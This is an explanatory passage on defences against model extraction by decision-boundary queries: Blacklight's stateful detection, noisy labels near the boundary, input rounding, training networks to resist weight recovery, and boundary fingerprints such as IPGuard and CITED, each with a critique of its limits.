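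Blacklight compares each query with stored queries from every account, so splitting an attack across accounts doesn't help the attacker. It rejects queries instead of banning accounts, so a false alarm does less harm to an honest customer. An earlier detector cleared its records after each detection and caught under 2% of attack queries on CIFAR-10. Attackers who continued from new accounts still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

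Blacklight also has to clear its records, perhaps once a day, because storage is limited. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset. The fastest needed 1,092 resets, or about three years if resets are daily. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers who adapt to such detectors can defeat them, including Blacklight.

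In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) proved a more general limit on defences that judge clients by their queries alone. If such a defence runs efficiently and lets honest clients use the model freely, it can't also stop every efficient extraction of models that a modest-sized decision tree can compute. The proof assumes that a standard cryptographic problem, learning parity with noise, is very hard, and it relies on attacks whose queries no efficient test can tell from honest ones. Bisection isn't an attack of that kind, so the theorem doesn't rule out detecting it, but a defence that catches bisection isn't guaranteed to stop other attacks.

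### Returning wrong labels near the boundary

Many defences alter a classifier's probabilities but leave the top class unchanged. *D-ADD* notes that they give almost no protection against attackers who use only the label. If an operator returns only hard labels, the remaining options are to withhold the label or return a wrong one. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely class after an alarm, which could make the attacker think the input has crossed a boundary.

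Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, proposed a layer that works without first detecting an attack. With two classes, it flips the label with a fixed probability p whenever an input lies within a chosen distance of the boundary. They set p to limit how much a pair of answers from this zone reveals. If p is 25% and the two true labels were equally likely to match or differ, seeing two matching answers raises the odds that the true labels match to only 5 to 3.

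A questioner can overcome independent label flips by repeating each query and taking the majority label. The table shows how many queries a 20-step bisection needs for at least a 95% chance of getting every step right, if every query falls in the noisy zone. The last column divides 20 bits by the information in one noisy answer, which gives roughly the number of queries an ideal search would need.

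| Flip probability p | Repeats per step | Total queries | Ideal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 9 | 180 | 38 |
| 25% | 27 | 540 | 106 |
| 40% | 193 | 3,860 | 688 |

In practice, the early steps of a binary search fall outside the zone where the operator flips labels. Suppose the lender flips labels only for debts between 19 and 21 when income is 50. A search between 0 and 100 gets five correct answers before its first query enters that zone. Those answers place the limit between 18.75 and 21.875, so the noise hides only where the limit lies within that range.

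The server can make repeated queries useless by always giving the same answer to the same input, for example by using the input and a secret key to decide whether to flip the label. But debts of 20.31 and 20.32 are different inputs with separate flips, so a questioner can still average out the flips by querying neighbouring inputs. If the server gives a whole block of neighbouring inputs the same flip, the wrong labels become part of a new, jagged boundary, which a questioner can locate like any other.

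This protection gives some honest customers near the boundary the wrong decision. If 4% of applicants fall in the zone and p is 25%, 1% of all applicants are affected. They can't correct the error by applying again if answers are fixed, but if answers aren't fixed, an applicant who should be refused can resubmit the same form and expect an approval after about four attempts.

Flipping answers reduces accuracy less where the classifier is often wrong. If it labels 60% of inputs in the zone correctly, flipping a quarter of its answers lowers that to 55%.

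### Accepting less precise inputs

An operator can also round inputs before classifying them, so that bisection can't locate the boundary more precisely than one rounding step. Suppose the lender rounds income and debt to the nearest $1,000. At an income of $50,000, the label then changes at a debt of $19,500 instead of $20,000. The lender would wrongly refuse an applicant who owes $19,600, whose unrounded score of 0.12 qualifies for approval.

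This does little to hide a linear boundary, because the questioner can measure its slope over a long distance. At an income of 150, the label changes at a debt of 86.5. The measured slope is therefore 67/100, or 0.67, and the true slope is 0.667.

Rounding offers little protection against a search for one altered image, because the attacker can account for it, as Sitawarin and colleagues did. It also barely hinders training a copy, since an attacker can send ordinary image files. It should be much more effective against the recovery of a neural network's weights, which needs far finer bisections than such files allow.

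### Training a network to resist weight recovery

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, change the network instead of its answers. The attacks on ReLU networks need to isolate one neuron at a time. If two neurons in a layer had identical weights and biases, they would always switch together, and each bend would show only their combined effect. Kurian and Aysu therefore add a penalty during training,

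loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons in the same layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Protecting the first layer may be enough, because the attacks need it to reach the later ones. The defence adds no work when the network answers queries.

In tests of the defence, an attack that reads numerical outputs extracted unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but had not extracted the protected versions after 48 hours. On handwritten digits, the defence changed accuracy by −0.92 to +0.83 percentage points.

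A test limited to 48 hours gives little evidence of how the defence would hold up against a more patient or better-designed attack. In one network, Kurian and Aysu calculated that the share of inputs on which the least similar pair of neurons behaved differently fell from 74% to 0.17%. That is still about one random input in 590, and attackers send millions of inputs. They acknowledge that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security and only makes the search harder in practice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, have since recovered every first-layer signature in six protected digit networks, again from numerical outputs.

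### Using the boundary to prove ownership

An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to recognise a copy. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) proposed in *IPGuard* that the owner choose inputs near their classifier's decision boundary and record the labels it gives them. The owner later sends the same inputs to a suspect classifier and counts the matches. Matches on these inputs should distinguish copies much better than matches on a clear picture of a dog, which nearly all classifiers label the same way.

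Suppose a copy matches the owner's label on 80% of such inputs, and an independent classifier on 60%. An owner who tests 100 inputs and treats more than 70 matches as a sign of copying would miss about 1.1% of copies and wrongly flag about 1.5% of independent classifiers. These figures assume the matches are independent of each other. Classifiers trained on similar data share some mistakes, so the real error rates could be higher.

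*CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. It ranks the nodes by how close the top two classes are and by the entropy of the class probabilities. As printed, the formula sets the first quantity to zero for every node, so only the entropy affects the ranking. The owner's "signature", which can be built without changing the classifier, consists of the most uncertain nodes and some others that resemble them or have neighbours with different labels.

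In their main tests, Shen and colleagues compared 15 copies with 15 independently trained classifiers. They also tested a more advanced type of network on seven datasets. When the test used labels, a randomly chosen copy matched the signature better than a randomly chosen independent classifier 75.7% of the time on the hardest dataset and 99.9% on the easiest. Guessing would give 50%. Three watermarking methods, which train the classifier to give planted answers, scored between 16% and 71%.

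Shen and colleagues trained even their "label-level" copies on the victim's logits, which carry more information about the boundary than the hard labels a label-only attacker sees. A copy trained on hard labels may match the signature less well and be harder to recognise.

Their theoretical guarantee is also weakest where the method needs it. It treats a copy as the original with slightly altered weights, and bounds the chance that a node keeps its label by

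1 − (C − 1) exp(−γ²/8σ²),

where C is the number of classes, γ is the gap between the top two logits and σ measures the alteration. At the boundary γ is zero. With seven classes, the formula then says only that the probability is at least −5.

The method assumes that independently trained classifiers have distinct boundaries, even with the same data and architecture. The earlier example of two similarly accurate models with many conflicting predictions supports this. But classifiers with distinct boundaries can still give the same label to many of the chosen nodes. On the hardest dataset, an independent classifier matched the original more closely than a copy did in about a quarter of the comparisons, so a high match alone would be weak evidence of copying in a dispute.

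Shen and colleagues also assume that attackers query near the boundary while ordinary users stay where the classifier is confident. They say their experiments confirm this, but none of those experiments varies where the attacker's queries fall. Correia-Silva and colleagues carried out their attack without looking for the boundary. Honest users also sometimes query near it. A loan applicant just short of approval, for example, has more reason than most to change the figures slightly and try again.
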